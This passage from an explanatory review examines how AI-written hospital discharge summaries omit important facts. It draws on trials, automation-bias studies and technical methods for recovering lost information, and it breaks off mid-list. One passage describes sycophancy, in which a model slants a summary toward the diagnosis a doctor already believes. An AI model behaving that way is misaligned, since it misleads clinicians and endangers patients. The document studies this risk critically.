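In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, 11 hospital doctors used a tool called MedAgentBrief in their daily work, according to Jill Hughes of TechTarget. The tool gave them drafts of the hospital-course section written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In feedback on 100 summaries, the doctors reported omissions in 25 percent, inaccuracies in 20 percent and hallucinations in 2 percent, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. They generally rated the risk of harm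 as low.

Lin and colleagues' reviewers confirmed more than five omissions per summary written by the same model. The two systems used the model differently, but much of the gap probably comes from how the omissions were found. Busy doctors report the omissions they happen to notice, whereas the reviewers had a list of possible omissions to check.

The Stanford tool also brought up facts that a doctor might have missed. One doctor, who often met complex patients only shortly before discharge, told Stanford University (2026) about a summary that highlighted a patient's anemia, which was not central to the stay but which the patient's primary care team needed to know about. The man's nodule is the same kind of finding. Stanford kept the tool in routine use for six months after the pilot, then turned it off in April 2026 ahead of a similar product from its record-software supplier.

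### Doctors' own summaries

It is hard to tell from an omission rate whether AI makes care worse without knowing how much doctors leave out. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cites more than fifteen years of research in which ordinary discharge reports were often incomplete or late. In *CareTransition-Audit*, Dasula, Desikan and colleagues (2026) turned a discharge framework into a checklist of 46 questions and had 11 language models apply it to 50 existing summaries from a Boston hospital. Average completeness ranged from 54.9 to 74.2 percent, depending on which model graded the summaries. The summaries clearly had gaps, but the exact figure is uncertain because even the best models agreed only moderately with clinicians.

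*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared omissions in summaries of 100 San Francisco hospital stays, each lasting three to six days. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of each summary from all the earlier notes. For each stay, two hospital doctors checked its version and the original doctor's version against those notes without knowing which was which. An error counted if either doctor found it.

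| Average | GPT-4 Turbo | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Potential harm of each error (0 to 7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Potential harm of the whole summary (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The model left out twice as much as the doctors did. Omissions accounted for five of the model's six most harmful errors and all five of the doctors'. The model's individual errors were no more dangerous than the doctors', but it made more of them, which probably explains why its summaries scored higher for overall harm. The difference in hallucinations could be due to chance, and some of the doctors' apparent hallucinations may have been true facts that nobody had written in the notes.

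Truncation didn't cause these omissions either, because the researchers excluded stays with more than 31,000 tokens of notes and the model's window held 128,000. The man's record would have been too long for the study. Reviewers rated the AI summaries as less comprehensive but more concise and had no overall preference between the two kinds of summary, so some of the omissions may result from the AI summaries being shorter.

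*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* found a similar trade-off between completeness and conciseness at a Dutch academic hospital. Eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. The AI summaries, produced by a tool built into the record system, were more concise than the doctors' and equally correct, but their median completeness score was 4.5 out of 5, against 5 for the doctors'. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5 percent of cases and the AI summary in 85.3 percent.

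In a London trial, clinicians checked 649 discharge summaries by doctors and 645 by GPT-4o mini against the full records (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, 2026, *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries*). Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that 26.2 percent of the AI summaries scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1 percent of the doctors'. The gap was wider, at 26.8 percent compared with 51.5 percent, in the section for plans and requested actions, where a request to repeat a scan in six months would appear.

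These results do not necessarily contradict those from San Francisco, because the harm scores combine missing and incorrect information and so do not show which summaries omitted more. The prompt may also have improved the results, because clinicians helped design it. An earlier study at a group of five London hospitals, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, describes a template with separate instructions for the clinical summary and the plan. The doctors also seem to have set a lower standard in London, where about half of their plans had a high harm score. The typical stay was three days, though, so the study provides little evidence about records as long as the man's.

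The Stony Brook University study is closer to the man's case because it used longer hospital stays and a newer model, GPT-5.2. Physician reviewers compared AI and doctors' summaries for 60 cases and preferred the AI version 95 percent of the time, according to Newsday's *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better* (Spangler, 2026). They also found fewer clinically relevant omissions in the AI summaries. The two did not differ significantly in potential harm, but 60 cases are too few to reveal a difference in rare, serious errors.

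This reverses the earlier San Francisco result on omissions. Newer models may write more complete summaries, or the doctors at Stony Brook may have left out more because long stays are harder to summarize by hand. A fair test would give the old and new models the same records. Still, GPT-4's omission rate is poor evidence of how much a current model would leave out in a hospital.

The amount doctors edit a draft is a poor measure of its errors. In *Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025), a study at NYU Langone Health, resident physicians revised drafts written by an AI tool and by other doctors. The residents changed a smaller share of the AI drafts, but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in them, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review.

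Doctors and models can also make the same mistake. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, 21 emergency physicians compared one-line patient summaries by a model and by doctors. One reviewer preferred the model's summary because the doctor's had left out a history of irregular heartbeat that might explain a fall. Another preferred a doctor's summary because it mentioned earlier drug-resistant bacteria. In a third case, both summaries listed a blood clot in the brain that doctors had initially suspected but the final scan did not seem to show. Auditors using the doctor's summary as their standard would have marked the model's correct.

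### Omissions without a depth

Hardly any of these audits recorded where in the source the missing fact was, so the closest substitute is the section of the note it came from. In an emergency note, the history usually comes near the start and the physical examination nearer the middle, and GPT-4 omitted examination findings twice as often as details of the history. This fits the lost-in-the-middle pattern, but an examination section also lists many small findings, most of them normal, so a model might drop more of them wherever the section appeared.

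Complaints about outdated summaries are just as ambiguous. At Children's Health in Dallas, nurses evaluated 117 summaries of surgeons' notes and rated the AI versions higher than the surgeons' in seven of nine respects. *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) suggests that the two exceptions were accuracy and being up to date. The model may have received the latest information and left it out, or the surgeon may have added it after the software produced the summary.

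Recording the depth of each omission would help, but only if auditors also recorded the depth of the relevant facts that the summary included:

Omission rate at a given depth = relevant facts omitted at that depth ÷ all relevant facts at that depth

Omission counts can make it look as if a model loses late information when the last part of the records simply contains more relevant facts. Suppose an audit finds 20 omissions from the last third of the records and 10 from the first third. If the last third had 80 relevant facts and the first third had 20, the omission rates are 25 and 50 percent, so the model was better at using late facts.

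Lin and colleagues' program flags particular sentences in the record and already uses their position within the note, and the note's position within the stay, to judge their importance. Auditors could save those positions and record whether each sentence was in the text the model received. This would distinguish facts lost to truncation or note selection from facts the model received but left out. It would not separate the effect of position from other differences between early and late facts, such as how often other notes repeat them.

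## How clinicians act on an incomplete summary

Audits count the facts missing from a summary, but not every missing fact harms a patient. Harm occurs only if the fact matters for the patient's care, the clinician doesn't find it elsewhere, and its absence changes the clinician's decision.

### From a missing fact to a missed scan

The man's nodule might be an early cancer, and missing the six-month repeat scan could delay treatment until the cancer has spread.

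A summary can also mention the nodule but leave out what to do about it. *Prospects for AI clinical summarization* (Lee, Vogt and Kumar, 2024) describes Chien and colleagues' test of older models on neuroradiology reports. The models often omitted critical information at the end of a report, typically the treatment or the patient's outcome. Radiologists usually put their recommendations at the end too, so a model with the same weakness could omit the recommendation for a repeat scan.

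The family doctor might still learn about the nodule from the radiologist's report or from the man, but probably not from browsing the record. Lee and colleagues cite data on 155,000 US physicians, who spent an average of 5 minutes and 22 seconds per patient encounter reviewing the chart. At 250 words a minute, a doctor could read less than 4 percent of the man's record in that time, and reading all of it would take almost two and a half hours.

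Automatic alerts about test results are not a dependable backup either. In a survey of 2,590 primary care physicians that Lee and colleagues cite, about 70 percent received more alerts than they could handle, and almost 30 percent reported missing test results. Clinicians overlooked recorded facts long before AI summaries existed. In another study, 29 percent of preventable drug injuries involved clinicians who lacked information that was already in the record.

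A later check is more likely to catch an omission that leads to a wrong order than one that leads to no order. If the summary left out the penicillin allergy and a doctor prescribed penicillin, the prescribing software or a pharmacist could still stop the order. But a family doctor who doesn't know about the nodule never orders the scan, so there is nothing for anyone to question unless the hospital separately tracks incidental findings.

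The four steps multiply:

Patients harmed = patients with an important fact × share of summaries that lack it × share of clinicians who don't find it elsewhere × share of those patients whom the changed decision harms

Suppose 1,000 patients have a nodule like the man's, 10 percent of the summaries omit it, and clinicians find 70 percent of the omitted nodules in some other way. Thirty patients then miss their repeat scan. At the Danish rate of 3.6 percent, about one of the 30 would have lung cancer within a year of the nodule's discovery.

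This calculation can underestimate the harm because the steps are not independent. A model may be more likely to omit a fact that appears only once in the record, and that fact is also harder for a doctor to find. If clinicians found only 40 percent of the omitted nodules, 60 patients would miss the scan and about two of them would have cancer.

### Checking for something that isn't there

Doctors catch false statements in a summary more easily than omissions. If the summary puts a nodule in the wrong lung, a doctor can search the record for "nodule" and find the mistake in a minute, but if the summary doesn't mention a nodule, the doctor has no reason to search for one.

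In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, Ashoo (2026) writes that a physician checking an AI answer has to confirm that the sources contain the information, that the model interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows from the evidence and suits the patient. All three checks start from what the model wrote. The man's summary would easily pass the first two, and it would fail the third only if the doctor already knew enough about the stay to see that something was missing.

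Doctors notice some gaps because they expect a summary to contain certain things. If it mentions a scan for a blood clot but gives no result, a careful reader will look for the result. But if it says the scan showed no clot and omits a nodule found on the same scan, it seems complete, and the reader has no reason to look for the nodule.

In a San Francisco study, Williams and colleagues found that inaccuracies and hallucinations were most common in the plan section of a summary, while omissions were concentrated in other sections. A doctor who checked mainly the plan would therefore miss many of the omissions.

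### How many errors clinicians catch

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at one pediatric emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents that staff either assembled from standard templates or edited from a language model's draft. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them in the AI group. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them.

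| Error in the AI drafts | Total | Clinicians fixed | Clinicians left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions that the record did not support | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviations expanded to the wrong term | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

The numbers are small, but the difference is too large to be chance. A clinician who has just seen the child is likely to notice an invented symptom, but a wrong expansion is harder to notice because it is a plausible medical term where one belongs. Yesil gives no detection rate for omissions. That rate could be lower than 27 percent, because an omission leaves nothing on the page to notice, or higher, because a clinician may remember what belongs in the document.

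The trial was more reassuring about consequences. Families in the two groups understood their documents equally well, and the researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final medical records as seriously consequential. However, with no serious errors found in 58 AI-assisted records, the true rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. A child's emergency visit also produces far less information than a long hospital stay, so there is less to lose.

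Junior clinicians did much worse in a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to Ashoo, they detected only 15.8 percent of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13 percent of them found none. They did no better when the stakes were higher. The encounters were simulated, so the clinicians had no memory of a real patient to compare with the text. This may explain part of the gap between their result and the 82 percent in the pediatric trial. The man's family doctor would be closer to the junior clinicians' position, because the doctor would be reading about a stay that happened elsewhere.

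In a South Korean study reported by JUCM, six emergency physicians produced discharge notes for 50 cases, both by hand and with an AI draft. Raters scored the notes for completeness from 1 to 5, giving the handwritten notes 4.03, the unedited drafts 4.34, and the drafts that physicians had edited 4.23. The AI helped, but the physicians' editing made the drafts slightly less complete, though they may have cut details on purpose to keep the notes short. This evidence about omissions is indirect, but it does not support the idea that a reviewing doctor will generally restore what a model left out.

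A draft's omissions affect other clinicians only if they carry over into the final document. In a nine-week pilot at a Dutch academic hospital, 21 residents and 4 physician assistants generated 379 drafts. Nadalini (2026) reports that these clinicians copied AI text in 58.5 percent of admissions and that 29.1 percent of the final letters contained recognizable AI content. Many evidently rewrote or ignored the drafts. But a clinician can also use a draft as a checklist without keeping its wording, and the letter would then omit the nodule even though it contained no recognizable AI text.

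### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. *NEJM AI* published a randomized trial of it in April 2026. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers recruited physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and let them decide whether to use AI. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They worked through six invented cases with suggestions available from GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious mistakes.

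The group with flawed suggestions scored 76 percent and the other group 90 percent, according to Ashoo. Only about 70 percent of the participants in each group consulted the suggestions, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. If those who didn't consult them scored the same in both groups, the difference among those who did would be about 20 percentage points instead of 14.

The trial does not establish how much of that difference is harm, because the comparison group's correct advice may have raised its score and no group worked without AI. Ashoo also writes that training in AI made no difference to the bias. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained physicians are still vulnerable, but it cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

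The physicians in the trial had the full case and could have overruled the AI. A doctor who has only a summary could reason perfectly and still miss the nodule because the summary left it out. With summaries, automation bias causes harm earlier, when the doctor decides whether to open the record.

The order in which doctors see information seems to matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgment. The effect appeared among both physicians and laypeople, and was particularly strong when the AI's explanation came first. Doctors nearly always see a summary first, because its purpose is to orient them. Reading the latest notes before the summary might reduce the bias, but doctors would lose some of the time the summary was supposed to save.

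Neither experiment measured what happens when a summary lacks a fact. A direct test would give doctors the same case with a complete summary, a summary that leaves out one important finding, or no summary, and let all of them open the full record. The share of doctors who found the missing fact would replace the invented 70 percent in the calculation above.

### How an accurate summary can steer a decision

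Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan argued in *JAMA* in January 2024 that accuracy is not enough. DistilINFO's *Safeguarding Generative AI for Responsible EHR Data Summarization* (2024) explains that a model can write different summaries of the same record, and that the differences can change how a clinician interprets the case.

Two accurate summaries of the man's stay could lead a doctor to act differently. One opens with heart failure, lists the new medications and mentions the nodule in its last line. The other opens with the nodule and the date by which it needs a scan. A family doctor with ten minutes for the visit might spend them on the medications after reading the first summary, but book the scan after reading the second. A test of faithfulness would give both summaries the same score because every statement in them is true.

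Goodman and colleagues were also concerned about sycophancy, a model's tendency to produce what the user seems to want. Suppose a doctor who still believes the first diagnosis asks for a summary of the man's pneumonia. A sycophantic model might include the fever, the cough and the antibiotics, but give little space to the change of diagnosis. The doctor would then take the summary as independent support for the belief that had shaped it.

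According to EHRIntelligence, proposed standards for summarization tools would go beyond accuracy and include stress tests for sycophancy and for small but clinically important errors. Under the proposal, developers would measure the tools' benefits and harms in clinical tests before wide release, and people from outside the few large technology companies would help write the standards.

This was a viewpoint article, so it describes how a summary could influence a decision but doesn't measure how often this happens. Doctors also influence each other's decisions. A colleague describing a patient over the phone chooses what to mention first, and may be just as attached to the first diagnosis. The main difference may be scale, because a model that tends to put incidental findings last would do so in every hospital that uses it, while one doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients.

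### What clinicians gain

An AI summary should be compared with what the clinician would have known without it, which is often not much. A radiologist may know little more about a patient than the indication, which is the short reason for the scan that the referring doctor writes on the order. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco had language models write indications from patients' notes. Sohn Lab's *Large Language Models Improve Clinical History Summarization for Radiology* reports that twenty radiologists rated the best models' versions as more comprehensive and more factual than the referring clinicians' own. If the man had a chest scan for a cough two years later, the order might say only "cough". A model that had found the nodule in his record could prompt the radiologist to look for it.

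The London trial suggests the same for discharge summaries. Yesil reports that the doctors' versions scored worse for potential harm than the AI's. A tool that omits some facts can still leave the next clinician better informed.

Time savings vary. In the South Korean study, the median time to write a note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. In the Dutch pilot, 86.9 percent of users said the tool saved them time. Yesil (2026), in *AI Discharge Summaries Cut Physician Cognitive Fatigue*, reports a saving of barely three minutes per note but a meaningful reduction in burnout. In three minutes, a clinician could read about 750 words, or 2 percent of the man's record. That is far too little to check fully for omissions, but it could cover the conclusions of his radiology reports.

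In *AI Chart Summaries Cut Radiologist Workloads*, Yesil (2026) reports that chart summaries reduced radiologists' evaluation time by 17 percent with no drop in diagnostic accuracy or safety. The article does not identify the study behind the figure or explain how safety was measured. A small study could also miss the effect of omissions. If a missing fact changed the reading of one scan in 200, researchers would need about 600 scans for a 95 percent chance of including even one such case.

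The same article mentions savings of up to 40 percent in practice, a figure that also appears in research on a different kind of tool. At Northwestern's hospitals, a model drafted reports from X-ray images. The average time to complete a report fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, or 15.5 percent, and some radiologists saved as much as 40 percent, according to Physics World. The study covered 23,960 X-rays, so the saving is well established, but it is little evidence that a tool that condenses a patient's history is safe.

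Some of the trade-off between speed and completeness is avoidable. AuntMinnie's *Zero-shot LLM pipeline could improve imaging workflows* compares three models that summarized patients' charts for radiologists reading cancer scans.

| Completeness | Cost per summary | Time per summary |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | $0.004 | 12.7 seconds |
| 66.7% | $0.154 | 404 seconds |
| 95.5% | $0.030 | 221 seconds |

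The most complete model costs less than three cents more per summary than the cheapest. It also takes three and a half minutes longer, but this matters little if the software prepares the summary before the radiologist sits down. The researchers estimated that the time saved could bring in $19,525 to $70,942 a year per radiologist, so a practice would have little reason to save a few cents by accepting a summary that lacks a third of the relevant information. They had not yet tested the system in clinical use.

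### Who is responsible for checking

In the United States, responsibility falls mainly on the doctor. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license physicians, adopted a policy in April 2024 that, as Ashoo quotes it, reads, "The physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI". The policy also acknowledges that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its output.

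The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions can fall outside that category if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, a test the FDA explains in its guidance on clinical decision support software. This test does little to catch omissions, because information missing from a summary leaves clinicians no statement to review.

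Goodman and colleagues warned in 2024 that models summarizing clinical notes lacked FDA oversight, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024). They considered tools that accept open-ended requests from clinicians the riskiest and probably the most useful, and urged the FDA to clarify its criteria before such tools spread.

In its April 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded visits, NHS England treats products that summarize with generative AI as likely to be medical devices and expects clinicians to review their output. In February 2026, senior doctors warned that AI discharge summaries could lose clinically relevant information, according to *AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn* (2026). Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London was then piloting such a tool as part of a government program to speed up discharges.

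Making doctors responsible for a summary gives them a reason to check it, but not the two and a half hours needed to read the record. Hospitals could measure how well this checking works, but many seem not to. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a major review which found that health systems tracked users' satisfaction with AI scribes and neglected patient safety. Satisfaction is an especially poor guide to omissions, because a doctor who never learns about the nodule doesn't know the summary left it out.

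None of these trials and pilots documented a patient injury that investigators traced to a fact missing from an AI summary. That is weak evidence of safety. The pediatric trial, for example, did not follow the children's long-term health. To report such an injury, someone would also have to connect events that may be years apart. If the man developed lung cancer, a doctor at another hospital might find the old radiology report and conclude that the family doctor had forgotten the repeat scan. To trace the error further, an investigator would have to know that a model drafted the discharge summary and have a copy of the draft.

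Yesil recommends that hospitals compare unedited AI drafts with the final documents to see which errors clinicians failed to fix. This would have exposed the 16 wrong abbreviations in the pediatric trial, but it would not expose the omitted nodule, which would be missing from both versions. To find that omission, the hospital would have to compare the summary with the patient's record.

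## Trials of methods that recover lost information

A clinician with five minutes for a chart cannot make up for a summary that omits the nodule, so researchers have tried to make the models' summaries more complete. Some changed how the model receives the text, and others changed the prompt or the model itself. Methods designed for hospitals add a step before the model writes the summary, such as choosing which facts to cover, or afterward, such as checking for missing ones. Most trials used news, scientific papers or lists of facts instead of patient records.

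### Summarizing in blocks

Shortening a long input can keep a passage from getting lost in it. Ravaut and colleagues tested two methods that split a document into blocks of about 1,500 words. In hierarchical summarization, the model summarizes each block and then summarizes the summaries. In incremental summarization, it summarizes the first block, then reads each later block together with the summary so far and updates the summary to include the new material. Both methods also need less computation, because the computation required for attention grows with the square of the input's length.

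For the trial, the researchers built MiddleSum, a set of 225 documents in which nothing important comes early. They included a document only if the first sentence that matched its human summary was at least 1,200 words in. Despite the name, the important content can be near the end as well as in the middle. The table shows how many word pairs the models' summaries shared with the human ones, scored out of 100.

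| Model and context window | One pass | Merged block summaries | Running summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 4,000 tokens | 10.96 | 11.33 | 12.56 |
| Llama-2-13B, 4,000 | 11.07 | 10.24 | 11.90 |
| Xgen-7B, 8,000 | 8.92 | 9.87 | 9.11 |
| Mistral-7B, 8,000 | 7.16 | 10.78 | 10.15 |
| GPT-3.5, 16,000 | 12.33 | 8.59 | 12.04 |

Each of the four open models gained from at least one of the methods, but GPT-3.5 gained from neither. On sets of news articles, merging lowered GPT-3.5's score from 10.53 to 6.36. On medical articles from PubMed, all four open models improved with both methods. Ravaut and colleagues think scientific papers suit this approach because they are already divided into sections.

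Truncation probably explains part of the gains. The documents averaged about 11,300 tokens, so the Llama models did not receive most of a typical document in one pass, but received all of it when it was split into blocks. Mistral's gain on PubMed, from 9.56 to 13.71 with merging, is better evidence that shorter inputs help, because the average PubMed article fit in Mistral's window.

The results also depend on the measure. On government reports, a running summary raised the word-pair score of all five models, but the summaries from three of them shared fewer facts with the human summary than they did without it.

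### Why the same methods hurt GPT-4o

Wan and colleagues tried both methods on GPT-4o, treating each document or section as a block. They merged the summaries either all at once or two at a time. They also had the model summarize the documents in every order and combine the results, which should cancel out the effects of position. Five documents have 120 possible orders, so this would be impractical for a hospital stay with 20 notes.

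All of these methods produced less faithful summaries than an ordinary prompt in every collection. The running summary replaced the loss in the middle with a bias toward recent documents. GPT-4o tended either to keep its existing summary, which stayed faithful to the first document, or to concentrate on the newest document.

Both sets of results can be right, because the researchers measured different things. Ravaut and colleagues measured overlap with a human summary, which rises when a model covers more of the right material. Wan and colleagues measured faithfulness, which can fall even as overlap rises. A model that merges block summaries cannot check details against the original text, which it no longer has. It might mention the man's nodule but attach the six-month interval to his heart failure appointment.

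Processing a document in blocks helped most when a model could not handle it well in one pass. Neither GPT-4o, which had room for the whole input, nor GPT-3.5, which could fit most of the MiddleSum documents, gained overall. A current model with a million-token window also has room for long inputs, so it would probably gain less from blocks than Mistral did.

### The man's record in 24 blocks

Splitting the man's 36,000-word record into 1,500-word blocks would produce 24 blocks. The nodule is mentioned about a fifth of the way into the 20th, so its depth would change from 0.8 in the record to 0.2 in the block. That should help if the model favors information near the start of its input, but the mention can still be lost at several points.

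When the model summarizes block 20, it might keep the finding that there was no blood clot, since the scan was done to look for one, and drop the nodule. If the radiologist's report is split between two blocks, the finding and the recommendation could end up in separate summaries, or the model might keep only one of them.

The model could also miss the nodule when it merges the block summaries. If each summary has 100 words, the model must reduce 2,400 words to one page, and the nodule is again about 80% of the way through the text. The combined summaries are far shorter than the record, but Tao and colleagues found that models neglected late facts in lists of only 50 sentences.

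Suppose each step has a 95 percent chance of keeping a given fact. With a single merge, the fact goes through two steps and has a 90 percent chance of reaching the final summary. Merging two summaries at a time takes five or six steps and lowers the chance to about 75 percent. With a running summary, the nodule goes through five steps, one for its own block and four for later updates, and has a 77 percent chance. The penicillin allergy, in block 2, goes through 23 steps and has a 31 percent chance. Real losses would be less independent than this calculation assumes, because a model that treats the allergy as important once will probably do so again.

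Dividing the record by note instead of by word count would give the radiologist's report its own summary. That summary would have few findings to cover besides the nodule, although the nodule could still be omitted when the summaries are merged.

In *Optimizing Automatic Summarization of Long Clinical Records Using Dynamic Context Extension* (2024), Zhang, Fukuyama and colleagues avoided merging. They used a small model with a 2,048-token window on records from Kyoto University Hospital. The model read each entry in its own window and predicted the summary's next token separately for each entry. The software then used the least uncertain prediction, which may not have come from the most important entry. The system also sampled only about 15 percent of the entries, so it would usually miss a nodule mentioned in only one entry.

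The small model's summaries matched 8 percent of the doctors' text, compared with 15 percent for a much larger Gemini model that received all the entries. That is only about half as much, although the researchers describe the two as nearly equal.

### Telling the model where to look

Changing the prompt takes much less computation than the block methods. Ravaut and colleagues added a sentence asking the model to pay attention to the middle of the document as well. Word-pair scores on MiddleSum rose or fell by less than one point. Llama-2-13B still relied on the openings of documents, whereas both block methods reduced that reliance.

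Wan and colleagues told GPT-4o to focus on the documents at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. Telling it to focus on the top or bottom made its statements about those documents more faithful. Telling it to focus on the middle helped in only two collections. On PubMed, statements about the middle documents were most faithful when the model was told to focus on the top, so it was evidently responding to something other than the literal instruction.

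An instruction like this helps only if someone knows where the important facts are. If a hospital told its model to focus on the last third of each record, the summary might include the nodule but leave out the allergy.

Tao and colleagues instead asked models to use the whole input evenly. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 90B, which described a topic from 50 facts in English.

| Added instruction | Answer sentences the list supported | Recall from each quarter of the list |
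|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | Highest for the first quarter, lowest for the last |
| Use only the list | 75.9% | Smaller gap between first and last |
| Draw fairly on all parts | 61.5% | More even |
| Both | 78.7% | Much more even |

Asking the model only for balance made its recall more even, but a larger share of its answer came from outside the list. In a medical summary, such additions could be hallucinations, so it is safer to use both instructions together.

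The balance instruction also told the model to "avoid omitting details from any context, even if they seem less relevant". That is reasonable for 50 short facts, but no model could follow it while summarizing a hospital stay on one page. Covering all notes equally would also give routine daily notes as much space as the scan that found the nodule.

The researchers then used the combined instruction to produce five-sentence summaries of 232 meetings and 25 sets of tweets. The share of summary content that the source supported rose from 83.2 to 90.5 percent for the meetings and from 77.4 to 83.1 percent for the tweets. The summaries also matched human-written ones more closely, although an automatic judge rated the meeting summaries as slightly less relevant. These scores do not measure whether the summaries used more late material.

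Step-by-step reasoning lowered recall. When Tao and colleagues told models to work through each part of the list before answering, recall fell well below that of every prompt without this instruction. Much of the drop probably came from shorter answers, since a much shorter answer almost always scores lower on this measure of recall. GPT-4o's English answers shrank to about a third of their usual length, partly because the reasoning used up much of the output limit. With a higher limit, a model might reason first and still cover the late facts.

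### Correcting attention and retraining the model

Earlier researchers tried to remove the position effect from the model itself. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, began with the idea that a model's attention to a document has two main sources:

Attention = relevance of the document + bias of its position + noise

The researchers estimated the bias by putting the same meaningless document in each position and measuring how much attention it received. They then subtracted that amount from the attention the real document received in the same position. Suppose the first document gets 9 units of attention and the tenth gets 4, but the meaningless document gets 8 in first place and 1 in tenth. After the correction, the first document has 1 unit and the tenth has 3, so the tenth is more relevant.

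One test used a 7-billion-parameter model and 20 passages, with the answer in the middle. Ranking the passages by the model's ordinary attention put the right one in the top three 21 percent of the time, compared with the 15 percent expected from guessing. Correcting the attention for position bias raised this to 68 percent. The model's attention therefore contained information about which passage was relevant, but position bias had hidden it. Applying the correction while the model wrote its answers improved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

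A hospital that uses a commercial model through the developer's service usually can't change the model's attention. The correction was also designed for answering questions, which define what is relevant in a way that a request to summarize a record does not.

He, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Never Lost in the Middle*, instead trained a 13-billion-parameter model on examples that put the useful documents anywhere among misleading ones. The model learned to repeat the question, list the numbers of the documents that contained the evidence, and then answer. In 5 percent of the examples, no document had the answer, and the model learned to reply that it didn't know.

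In a test of matching a description to one of 20 passages, the trained model was about 99 percent accurate at all five positions the researchers tried. Most of the other open models lost accuracy both in the middle and toward the end. On questions with shuffled documents, the trained model scored 13.7 points higher than the best competing model.

The training didn't give the model an advantage in summarizing. On long meeting transcripts, it scored 15.6 for overlap with human summaries, while the best model available at the time scored 16.1. The training included no summarizing examples, and the meetings were longer than its 8,000-token limit. Learning to find a requested passage may not teach a model which facts to include in a summary when none are requested.

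Frontier models now retrieve text so reliably that they need neither method for this. Later uses of similar ideas had mixed results. In 2025, Cui and colleagues improved their models by training them on questions spread evenly across the text. In 2026, Michail and colleagues corrected a search model's attention, which helped when answers appeared late in the text but hurt when they appeared early.

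### Choosing the facts before writing

A hospital can also separate choosing what to include from writing the summary. Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2024) did this in *SPEER* with records from about 167,000 hospital admissions.

Their software first finds every mention of a medical problem, test or treatment in the notes. It groups mentions that mean the same thing, such as "WBC" and "white blood cell". The notes for an average hospital stay had 1,666 mentions in 473 groups, and only 5.7 percent of the groups, about 27, appeared in the doctor's summary. A separate encoder then predicts which groups belong in the summary, and the software marks their mentions in the notes. Before writing each sentence, the language model lists the marked terms it will use. These lists direct the model to particular passages and record what it has already covered.

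This method scored higher on automatic measures of coverage and faithfulness than both ordinary summarizing and simply listing the chosen terms in the prompt. The encoder also chose relevant terms better than the two language models did when they wrote without a plan.

The method could still miss the man's nodule. The encoder learned what is important from doctors' summaries, so it may have learned their omissions too. It also uses the number of mentions to judge importance, and the nodule has only one. In the rare stays with more than 1,024 groups, the software discards the groups with the fewest mentions before making any predictions. All of these choices make the method more likely to miss a fact that appears only once, wherever it is in the record.

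### What links to the source can reveal

Some systems link each statement in the summary to the passage it came from. A doctor can follow the link to check whether the passage supports the statement, which makes hallucinations much easier to catch. But a summary that leaves out the nodule has no link to the passage that mentions it.

In *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (2026), which continues their 2025 work, Landes, Rao and colleagues turn each sentence in the notes and in the doctor's summary into a graph of its meaning. They match the graphs to learn which kinds of source sentences belong in each section of a summary. For a new patient, the system selects sentences from the notes and copies them word for word, so every sentence in the summary has an exact source.

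A clinical informatics fellow and a final-year medical student rated the results from 1 to 5.

| Rating | 133 summaries of Boston intensive care stays | 5 summaries from the University of Illinois hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 5 | 5 |
| Readability | 3.05 | 2.4 |
| Completeness | 1 | 1.6 |
| Preference for the generated summary | 1 | 1 |

The Boston summaries got the highest possible score for correctness and the lowest possible for completeness. Landes and colleagues attribute the short summaries to the training data. Most source sentences, about 64,000 of 74,000 in the Boston set, matched nothing in the doctor's summary, so the system learned to discard most of what it read. The Boston data also lacked notes from outside intensive care, so some of the missing facts may never have been in the input.

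In principle, the links could also show the doctor every passage that the summary does not cite. But that list would be almost as long as the record if more than 80 percent of the record has no link even to a doctor's own summary.

Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TRACSUM*, separate the two kinds of error with two measures:

- Claim precision = facts in the summary that the reference supports ÷ all facts in the summary
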